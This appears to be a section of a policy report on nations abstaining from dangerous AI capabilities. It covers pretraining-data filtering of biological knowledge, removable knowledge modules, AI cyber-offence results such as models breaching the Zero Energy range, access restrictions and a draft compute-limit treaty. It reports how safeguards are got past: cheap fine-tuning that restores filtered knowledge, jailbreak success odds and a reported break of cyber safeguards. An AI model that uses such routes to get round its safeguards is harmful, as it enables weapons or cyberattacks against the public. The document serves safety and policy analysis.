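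An Anthropic experiment had a more modest result. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. The model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering reduced the model's margin above chance by about a third. It caused no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics or general knowledge. But the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so the experiment could not show how filtering affects a model that scores much higher.

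### Medicine as a stand-in

Rathi and Radford avoided this problem by choosing a subject that small models do learn. They tried to train models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters that lacked medical knowledge but still had knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for weapons knowledge because both overlap in a similar way with a related subject that the model should retain.

The researchers measured the loss by how much computing power an ordinary model would need to reach the same level in medicine. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on token-filtered text predicted medical writing only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead produced a model equivalent to an ordinary one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on questions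 from Indian and American medical exams. Its performance fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in other sciences or the humanities.

The effect of filtering grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging because commercial models are far larger. But the team warns that this trend could reverse in very large models, which might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses. Filtering also became much less effective when the team deliberately mislabelled some of the text.

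Lacking medical knowledge did not make the token-filtered models harder to control. The researchers trained them to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones. They declined medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary questions notably more often. The model trained with whole documents removed did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

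In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medicine out of the training data and also interrupted training every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting some of the medical text they had removed. This did little extra damage to the model's biology. At about one billion parameters, an opponent needed 20 times as much fine-tuning to restore the model's medical level as with filtering alone. That was still only 2.1 million tokens, roughly the length of fifteen novels and about 0.01% of the model's pretraining text.

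### Protein models and an 80-dollar recovery

Some of the most useful AI models in biology are not trained on ordinary text. Protein language models learn from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins, much as a chatbot learns from sentences. They can predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein or which parts of it touch when it folds. They are small, and their developers typically publish the weights.

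Developers of biological models already leave some data out of training. Evo 2, a model of DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants or other complex organisms. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing their models' weights.

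*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) compared protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, some trained on all proteins and others without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and the gap widened with model size. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. For other proteins, the two improved equally.

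The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral data it had left out of their training. Even for the largest model, restoring almost all of the lost performance took 12 to 20 hours on a single AI chip and cost $47 to $79. That excludes the cost of finding the data, but most of it is in public databases. Training on one family of viruses did little to improve the models' skill with others, so restricting access to the most sensitive data might slow recovery more than filtering does.

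In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson also question developers' reliance on filtering for models such as Evo 2. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that, in related tests, fine-tuning sometimes restored the excluded knowledge quickly. It also reports signs that the filtered models may already have contained some of that knowledge. This is a more serious problem than quick recovery, because it means that filtering the data may not prevent a model from gaining the ability.

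### Easy to undo, and for whom

O'Brien and colleagues' language models resisted fine-tuning longer than most, but fine-tuning them cost a similar amount. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a fine-tuning run of that length would take about 10 hours on a newer chip and cost about $50. The models' resistance is relative to other safeguards, which cost almost nothing to remove.

Computing power may not be an attacker's main expense, since O'Brien and colleagues think good text on the missing subject would be harder to obtain. The harmless test and data they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous equivalent might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require much expert help. So the barrier is higher for language models than for protein models, where the missing data is already public and in the right form. It also keeps out people who don't know how to fine-tune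 a model, though AI coding assistants are making that skill less scarce.

Larger models may also be more expensive to restore. In the protein study, restoring the largest model took three to six times as much computing as restoring one between a fifth and a quarter of its size. If cost kept rising in proportion to size, which nobody has tested, restoring a model with a trillion parameters would cost about $16,000 to $26,000. That would deter some individuals but would be a trivial expense for a government.

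A country that trains its models without this knowledge risks little, because it could probably recover the capability in days or weeks, whereas rebuilding a missile defence would take years. Its developers can keep the removed texts in storage and fine-tune a model on them if a threat appears. Rathi and Radford think a developer could put the missing material back fairly efficiently without retraining from scratch, because most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training.

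A rival has little reason to believe that a country has made this choice. It can download and test an open-weight model, which it couldn't do with a secret weapon, but the test covers only the published version. The government could have kept an unfiltered copy, or could restore the knowledge the day after signing an agreement, and satellites would not detect either. By contrast, when the United States destroyed its germ stocks after 1969, it would have had to produce new ones before it could use them.

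Rival states may not need much reassurance on this point. A government that wants a biological weapon can employ thousands of microbiologists, as the Soviet Union did, so it gains less from a chatbot's knowledge than a small group with no microbiologists would. The advantage a and the loss l are therefore probably small between major powers. Most of the danger comes from terrorists, lone attackers and accidents, which threaten every country.

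That makes abstaining alone fairly safe but also limits what it achieves. An attacker will choose the most helpful model available, so one capable, unfiltered open-weight model from China would largely undo an American effort. Filtering would help much more if all the leading developers of open-weight models did it. Their governments have reason to want this even if they don't trust each other, because they share the danger.

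### What a search engine can put back

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that non-experts would find hard without a particular scientific abstract and easy with it. Models trained on filtered data answered well when given the abstract. Many models now search the web, so they may find information their developers left out of the training data.

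The team doubts that this adds much danger, because an attacker who can give a model a search tool could use the tool directly. That is true for a single fact, but less so if the hard part is finding twenty papers, understanding them and noticing where they disagree, which capable models do well and untrained people do badly. A filter would therefore probably hinder a novice with a weak model more than a trained scientist with a strong one.

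One safeguard added after training made the filtered models much worse at answering biology questions, even when given the abstract. But none of the tested combinations of defenses withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

The evidence has other gaps. The largest language model in these filtering experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and it would not have competed with other open models of its size. Most tests measured how well a model answers questions or predicts text, not whether it can help someone through months of laboratory work. The experiments used stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, chosen because they were safe to publish. A frontier model may also be able to work out some of the missing facts from general scientific knowledge.

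### Removing a part of the model

Filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data removes it for every user, but some people need it. A developer that wanted one version for vaccine laboratories and another for the public would have to train two models, which is very expensive for frontier systems. Researchers have looked for a way to train one model and remove the dangerous knowledge from it.

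Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added small extra modules to a network, one for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the virology module always learns from it, while the general part of the network learns from only some of it. Most virology-specific knowledge therefore ends up in the module. After training, the developer can delete the module or leave it switched on for approved users.

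One training run produced an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Developers could keep or delete each module, giving 16 possible versions. The model's general performance was close to that of an ordinary model. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on that subject, and the approach needed a fifth of the computing power of training five separate filtered models. The pattern held for models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

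Deleting modules also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. With only half of the data labelled, the model with its modules deleted did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model given 60% of the training, while a filtered model did as well as one given 85%. Even the 60% figure is high because, at this size, much of a model's skill at predicting scientific text is general skill with language.

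Shilov and colleagues had earlier used a similar method to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The model learned general knowledge 6% less efficiently. Restoring its knowledge of biology took seven times as much fine-tuning as it did after unlearning, and about as much as it did after strict filtering.

According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the work by Roland and colleagues, the company has not used the method in any Claude model and may never do so. Anthropic also acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

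A country that trains a model with dangerous biological knowledge in a removable module has built the capability and is only withholding it. This is useful to its own scientists, but a rival will assume that the country's army has the complete model.

### The loss to medicine and defence

The same virology can help make a vaccine or a weapon, so the small losses in these experiments may understate the real loss. General-purpose models lost little ability outside the filtered subject, but vaccine researchers work within that subject. Filtering also weakened protein models most at predicting how mutations change a dangerous virus's proteins, a task where researchers studying the virus would want help.

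A narrower filter still weakens a model's predictions about viruses. Maiwald and colleagues compared two filters in protein models with 650 million parameters. One removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the data. The other removed only those from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11%, but it did about two-thirds as much damage to these predictions. It also removed data on the viruses that doctors most need to understand.

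A country whose models lacked knowledge of virology could also be slower to respond if somebody attacked it with a pathogen. This disadvantage is probably small as long as the country keeps the data, the computers and a team that has practised restoring the knowledge. During an outbreak, though, even a week's delay could lead to many more deaths. Keeping a complete model in a few secure laboratories would be safer, much as the United States kept defensive research after renouncing biological weapons.

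Most proposals therefore give the knowledge only to trusted people. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered model for the public and a complete one for approved users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive research only when a trusted scientist is using it. This arrangement suits biology because few people need the dangerous knowledge for their work.

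Choosing those people is difficult because a degree or a laboratory post doesn't prove good intentions. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). The company could see what they were doing only because Claude runs on servers it controls.

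### Who filters today

Filtering training data is common among the largest American developers. Shilov and colleagues list OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google among the adopters, and Rathi and Radford write that most frontier companies do some basic filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the companies they checked had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it judged the result, so outsiders can't tell a thorough filter from a superficial one. All the companies these papers name as filtering are American, while the makers of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

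Governments mostly leave the decision to the companies. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained after Anthropic's disclosure that the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction" (Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model* (2026)). Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage AI risks were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law.

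Laws in the EU and California require AI developers to manage serious risks, but not to leave dangerous biological knowledge out of their models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code published in 2025 lists filtering training data as one way to do this. A California law passed the same year requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model helps someone make biological weapons. A company can comply with either law by training its model to refuse dangerous requests and screening its answers, even though the knowledge stays in the weights.

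## Giving up AI for cyberattack

Hacking ability is harder to leave out of a model than knowledge of dangerous biology, because it is mostly skill with software. A country that gave up AI for cyberattack would therefore have to accept worse programming models, or keep the ability and restrict who uses it and for what.

### One skill with three uses

Suppose a program sets aside room for a name of 100 characters, but its author forgot to check how many the user types. A longer name spills into the neighbouring memory. Someone reading the code can find the flaw by noticing the missing check, and fix it by adding one. An attacker works out what the extra characters would overwrite, and whether that would give him control of the program. Finding, fixing and exploiting the flaw all require understanding what the program does with input its author never expected.

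A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Defenders want exploits too, because many reported flaws turn out to be harmless and a working exploit shows that a flaw is real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) suggests that the internet company Cloudflare got few false alarms from Claude Mythos Preview partly because the model was good at building exploits. The model did less well on curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, where it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

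AI models learned to find software flaws before they learned to exploit them. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, found more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS. But when Anthropic asked it to build exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Two months later, Mythos Preview did so reliably, though the test left out some of the browser's defences, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), a safety report by Anthropic.

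Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, mostly about building exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Epoch could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic's partners had also begun spending far more to find them.

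In principle, a country could stop at the February level and use AI that finds many flaws but rarely exploits them. But it would lose the most reliable way of checking which flaws matter. It would also have to keep its models from becoming much better at programming, unless developers can improve programming without improving exploitation.

### Where Mythos got its ability

Anthropic says AI's cyberattack abilities are hard to give up. In April it wrote that it had not explicitly trained its Mythos Preview model for these abilities, which emerged as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Autonomy here means carrying out a long series of steps without human help. Anthropic said the same improvements also made the model better at repairing software flaws.

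Millidge (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspects that the ability came mainly from reinforcement learning on cyberattack. He argues that the task suits this method almost perfectly because a computer can easily check whether an attack worked and the web offers an enormous variety of software to practise on. Anthropic had also been testing its models' hacking skills for safety reasons, so it could have turned those tests into training exercises. He adds that the gains were huge in cybersecurity, substantial in programming and smaller in most other areas, whereas larger pretraining runs usually improve everything modestly. A sudden jump in one ability, he argues, usually comes from training aimed at it, as happened with mathematics and programming competitions. Millidge has no inside information and calls his view highly speculative.

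Both accounts could be partly true. A company can truthfully say that it made no special effort to teach hacking even if many of its ordinary programming exercises resemble hacking. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article, reports the stronger claim that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all, which would directly contradict Millidge. Anthropic's safety report describes the training only in broad terms. It attributes the model's unusually fast general progress to particular advances by human researchers, without disclosing the details.

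A developer could settle much of this by giving two copies of a pretrained model the same further training, except that one gets no security exercises, and comparing how well they program and attack. If the copy without the exercises attacked nearly as well, the ability would come from general skill, and a country could remove it only by accepting a model that programs worse. If that copy programmed as well but attacked badly, Millidge would be right, and the developer should then measure how much extra training it needs to match the other copy's attacks.

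Millidge also expects developers to bring existing open-weight models to about the level of Mythos Preview with similar training, probably within a year. If models much smaller than Mythos get there, size and general ability were not the main obstacle. The security company AISLE says some small open models can already recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased, but recognising flaws is the part that earlier models already did well. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview in the spring, which suggested to AISI that the gains were not confined to one model family. That fits either account, because two companies can run similar exercises.

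Anthropic's account is more discouraging at first for a country considering abstention, because s, the value of the other abilities lost, would be large. On Millidge's account s would be small, because a country could leave the exercises out of training and still have a model that is excellent at programming. But he also thinks programming skill lets a model learn to attack so quickly. A government, or a thief with a copy of the weights, could then add the missing training at little expense. He writes that Anthropic's announcement gave away the real secret, which was how well such training works.

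### Do AI abilities rise together?

Researchers have looked for a general answer in test scores. They use factor analysis, which takes many models' scores on many tests and looks for a few hidden quantities that would reproduce the pattern. If models that do well in law also do well in chemistry and programming, one hidden quantity may account for most of the pattern. A 2026 study found that a single factor explained 72% of the shared variance, meaning the differences between models that show up on several tests at once. Other factors account for the remaining 28%, and each test also has differences of its own.

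An earlier Epoch AI analysis of benchmark scores likewise found one large general component, but also a second, specialised one. The second separated models that are good at long computer tasks but weaker at mathematics and images, as Anthropic's Claude models tended to be, from models with the opposite strengths. So a developer can favour one group of abilities over another. But programming and hacking probably both belong with the long computer tasks, so this does not show that a developer can favour programming over hacking.

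A strong general factor doesn't prove that there is one underlying ability. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Newer AI models similarly have more data, more computing power and better training methods than older ones, so their scores would rise together even if the abilities had nothing else in common. Companies also train their models on every subject that customers or test-makers care about, so the correlations can't predict what would happen if a developer deliberately left one out. Biology scores rise with the rest too, yet the filtering experiments removed much of the models' biology knowledge and left their general ability almost unchanged.

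Some hacking skills have also improved without others. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%, but success in evading detection hardly changed, from 51% to 52%. A country might therefore be able to hold back its AI's ability to evade detection. Defenders need this ability less than the other skills, though they need some of it to test their alarms.

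### Zero Energy

The strongest public evidence of what these models can now do comes from AISI, which builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, for practising attacks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of them, a small, weakly defended company network called The Last Ones. IAPS reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts.

The institute then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path for the models to find, and it followed many of the practices experts recommend to companies. On December 1, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken in on every run they completed, without human help. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five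 hours* (2026) gives the figures.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the range to last much longer.

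The institute switched off the models' safeguards for the test, and the public versions would have refused much of this work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in its setup gave the model a head start. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. A well-staffed bank is therefore probably safer than the result suggests, but most organisations are not that well protected. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, responded the same day. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) tells all organisations that their risks have changed.

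OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. It defines this level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal. OpenAI still sells GPT-6.2 Astra to the public, with safeguards. In April, Anthropic considered a weaker model too dangerous for general release.

### Choosing who gets the ability

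Leading developers have responded to these results by restricting access to the ability, and none has removed it from its models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations, on terms that allowed only cybersecurity work. It paid for up to $100 million of their use and gave $4 million to open-source projects.

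Anthropic's monitoring sorts requests by how likely they are to be innocent. Almost nobody has a good reason to ask for a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself. Some people have good reasons to ask for an exploit, though a malicious user could do serious harm with one. Requests to look for vulnerabilities are mostly innocent. Anthropic blocked none of these requests for its partners. In public models with strong cyber abilities, it planned to block requests for worms and most requests for exploits.

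OpenAI also limits who can use its models for advanced security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the public GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of a set of requests for such work, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a special version for approved defenders, answered 95%. A company can evidently make a model refuse almost all such requests and still sell it for programming. However, defenders without approval get the same refusals as criminals.

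Refusals also fail sometimes. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the time, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰). But OpenAI can watch an account across conversations and make the model more cautious with suspicious users, so later attempts should be harder. Anthropic says that breaking the cyber safeguards on its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models is extremely difficult but not impossible. In June, a report that someone had done so led to the suspension of both models.

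Restricted access is meant to give defenders time, and they have used some of it. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. But a fix protects only those who install it. In one survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, such as factories and power companies, only 15% installed fixes at least monthly. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. According to figures cited by IAPS, the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first known use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026.

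Attackers can also use AI more freely than defenders for now, as Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker loses little if his AI agent crashes a stranger's computer, but a hospital that lets an agent reconfigure its network may have to cancel operations. Giving the same model to both sides may therefore help attackers more for some years, which is the best argument for giving it to defenders first.

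### How long the head start lasts

Restricting access to a closed model no longer serves its purpose once an open-weight model matches it. In July, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the leading open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier, and on long simulated attacks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The safeguards on the open models barely hindered the testers.

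Barry's October estimate for Epoch AI, six to seven months, is at the upper end of that range. If it still holds, people will be able to download a model like GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027. The institute warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Criminals are already using the weaker open models. In September, officials had seen record numbers of repairs but no comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited only known weaknesses, combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to closed ones, with software that security professionals had written to test their clients' defences.

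How far the United States can extend its lead depends partly on how Chinese companies have kept the gap small. In September three American security agencies accused six of them, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is a common technique and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as standard practice in talks in July. Reuters reported in November that an American official regarded distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several reasons.

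If the American official is right, withholding a model keeps competitors from copying it as well as criminals from using it, because copying requires querying the model. Public models that refuse offensive requests also give a copier few examples of attacks. But they answer ordinary programming questions, so distillation can still pass on the programming skill that a model builds on when it learns to attack. The lag in cybersecurity does look longer than the roughly three months that Raschka measured for general ability in December. Chinese developers may have copied programming more easily than hacking, or spent less effort on security training. The difference may also mean little, since the two comparisons used different tests on different dates.

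If Chinese developers could do without distillation, as Millidge's argument implies, preventing them from using it would gain the United States little time. An agreement with China to keep such models closed would gain more, and China may have its own reasons to want one. Its top intelligence official has expressed concern about what frontier AI could do in cyberspace, and Chinese hospitals and power stations are also vulnerable to criminals who download a model.

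### A country that attacks only itself

An imaginary country renounces AI for cyberattack but has to protect 500 important networks, including those of ministries, hospitals and power companies. Its cyber defence agency tests each network four times a year by having a model try to break in. If each test costs $168, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, the 2,000 tests would cost $336,000 a year in model usage. Staff to supervise the tests and fix the weaknesses they reveal would cost much more.

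The country can keep the model, the software that directs it and the people who know how to use both. It can search its own programs for flaws, build exploits to confirm them, and check that each repair works. IAPS says the abilities that automate attacks can also automate this testing, which many organisations can't afford to do by hand. A country that gave up the ability altogether would have to rely on human testers while criminals attacked it with AI.

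A country that gives up AI for cyberattack loses the abilities that depend on knowledge of foreign targets and access to them. Attacking another country's electricity grid requires knowledge of its equipment, and attackers often get into a network long before they mean to damage it. A country that hasn't made these preparations can't retaliate in kind at once, even with an excellent model. Catching up used to take months or years, but that time may be shrinking. IAPS expects that countries with enough computing power could search for flaws in a target's software on demand instead of collecting them in advance, and on Zero Energy the models got into an unfamiliar network in hours or days.

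The country also has to decide whether its promise covers spying. Spies and saboteurs both begin by getting into a foreign network unnoticed, and most governments that can spy this way do. If the promise forbids spying, the country gives up one of its main sources of intelligence. If it doesn't, the country's agents will keep breaking into foreign networks, and a rival that discovers them can't be sure whether they came to read files or to shut something down.

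A rival could hardly tell from the tests that the country was keeping its promise, because the model, the staff and the exploits would all look the same as those of an offensive programme. Only the owner of the network would differ. The country could open its test records to inspectors, but those would list the weaknesses of its own hospitals and power stations, and a dishonest inspector could learn from them exactly how to attack. This is an especially severe form of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. A lack of attacks would not prove much either, since a state can build up an offensive capability for years before using it.

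A rival can more easily observe what the country does with the flaws it finds. Hospitals and power companies in both countries probably run much of the same software, so a test at home can produce an exploit that would work abroad. The country could promise to report every new flaw to the software's maker without delay. Suppose its tests find 300 flaws in a year, and it reports 290 and secretly keeps 10. The rival sees 290 reports and can't tell that ten are missing. But the 290 repairs also protect the rival if it installs them, whatever the country's motives were. If the rival later catches the country using an unreported flaw, it has evidence of a broken promise without having to prove why the country ran the tests.

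In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither the United States nor China would hack to steal business secrets for its own companies, though both remained free to spy for national security. The security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in break-ins by groups based in China, but the fall had begun about a year before the agreement. In 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, accused China of breaking the deal. A rule about purpose is hard to verify because the theft of aircraft engine plans looks the same to the victim whether the intruder works for an air force or an aircraft company.

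Giving up only AI for cyberattack would probably weaken a country less than giving up the model altogether. Offensive AI does little to protect a hospital from criminals, and a government that suffers a serious cyberattack from another state can answer with sanctions or, in the extreme, with conventional weapons. How much a country loses by being the only one to abstain therefore depends mostly on how quickly its organisations patch their software. A small country whose neighbour might invade is more exposed, because the neighbour could use AI to disrupt its power and communications in the first hours of a war, when the ability to retaliate later would be of little use.

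## Stopping short of superintelligence

The most ambitious proposal for abstention is to forgo superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet. Countries that agreed to this would keep today's models and go on developing narrower systems, such as software that drives cars or reads medical scans. They would not build more capable general-purpose models or let AI take over the research that produces them. By contrast, a country that gives up only AI for cyberattack still expects its models to improve every year.

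When the United States gave up germ weapons, it still had another kind of weapon that did the same job. An AI model's general ability has no such substitute, because the model uses it to write software, plan military operations and design drugs. A country that stopped improving it while a rival continued would fall behind in all of these at once. But a country that built a system it could not control might also lose everything, whatever its rivals did. In the earlier two-country model, the harm d and the loss l could each be as large as the destruction of the country.

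Recovery time is also harder to predict for AI than for a weapon. Suppose one country is six months ahead of another, and AI then doubles the speed of the leader's research while the other country continues at the old pace. After a year, the leader is ahead by eighteen months of progress at the old pace. The other country can close some of the gap by copying, but only if the leader releases something to copy.

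### AI that speeds up AI research

There is now some evidence of such a speed-up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Progress on vaguer work, such as deciding which experiments are worth running, may be slower.

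Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research that applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. In an amended securities filing on November 10, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It cited its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not what it had observed from current ones. METR thought Anthropic's earlier report, from August, had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore can't easily settle the disagreement, and a rival government would see even less evidence.

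Automated research can make an agreement to limit training ineffective. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. A model able to do AI research could therefore find better training methods without a large training run that inspectors could detect. Barnett concludes that governments would have to prevent anyone from training such a model. If METR is right, AI has already taken over part of the work, though doubling the speed of human researchers is still far from replacing them.

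### A draft treaty

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Barnett also works there and co-wrote the proposal, so his paper is not independent support for it. The team concedes that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

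The draft treaty forbids its members to build superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test whether a system met that definition, the treaty treats any unauthorized development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors don't have to prove what the developer intended, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention depends largely on purpose.

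The main limits are on the number of calculations used to train a model. The team would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Calculations used | Training a new model | Further training of a model older than the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Needs approval | Banned |
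| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |

The draft's upper limit on training is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train its V3 model, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose this limit because they expect models below it to be safe with current methods, and because it leaves room for methods to improve.

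A developer that wanted to train a model in the middle range would have to submit its code and data beforehand and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, on site. The United States and China would govern the treaty through a two-member council, and either could veto its decisions. A technical body under the council could tighten the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

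The technical body could exempt safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that it considered safe. Some exempt projects could exceed the upper limit under supervision. Companies could keep selling access to existing models. A country would therefore keep most of AI's current benefits and lose mainly future gains in general ability.

The exemptions depend on whether narrow systems can be separated from general ones. A system that learns only from X-rays is plainly narrow. But a medical model that can discuss a patient's history needs a broad command of language, which developers usually provide by training it on general text. A developer could describe a general-purpose model as a medical one, and the inspectors would need to examine its training data to tell the difference.

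### Counting chips

The draft regulates chips because inspectors can find them but can't see the calculations they perform. It measures computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Members would have to move any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared building that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any private individuals.

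Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so they take about a week to reach 10²² calculations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Training a large new model on one undeclared group of this size would therefore be slow. Training an older model further is easier to hide, because reaching the 10²³ limit would take only about ten weeks at full speed and anyone can download many of the older models. A violator with several undeclared groups could go faster if it could make them work together.

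Members would have 120 days to find and consolidate their chips. They would update a register of the chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Inspectors could check the register against sales records and electricity use. Large data centres are visible from orbit, as were the radars that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited. Small numbers of smuggled chips are harder to find because nobody has an accurate record of who bought them.

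Inspectors would then have to tell whether a declared chip was training a model or only running one. Engineers are working on tamper-resistant mechanisms inside chips that could report this, but Barnett says they have to advance beyond prototypes to withstand a government trying to defeat them. Until then, the draft gives inspectors continuous physical access. If that were not enough, Barnett suggests, countries could switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but they would lose the use of existing models.

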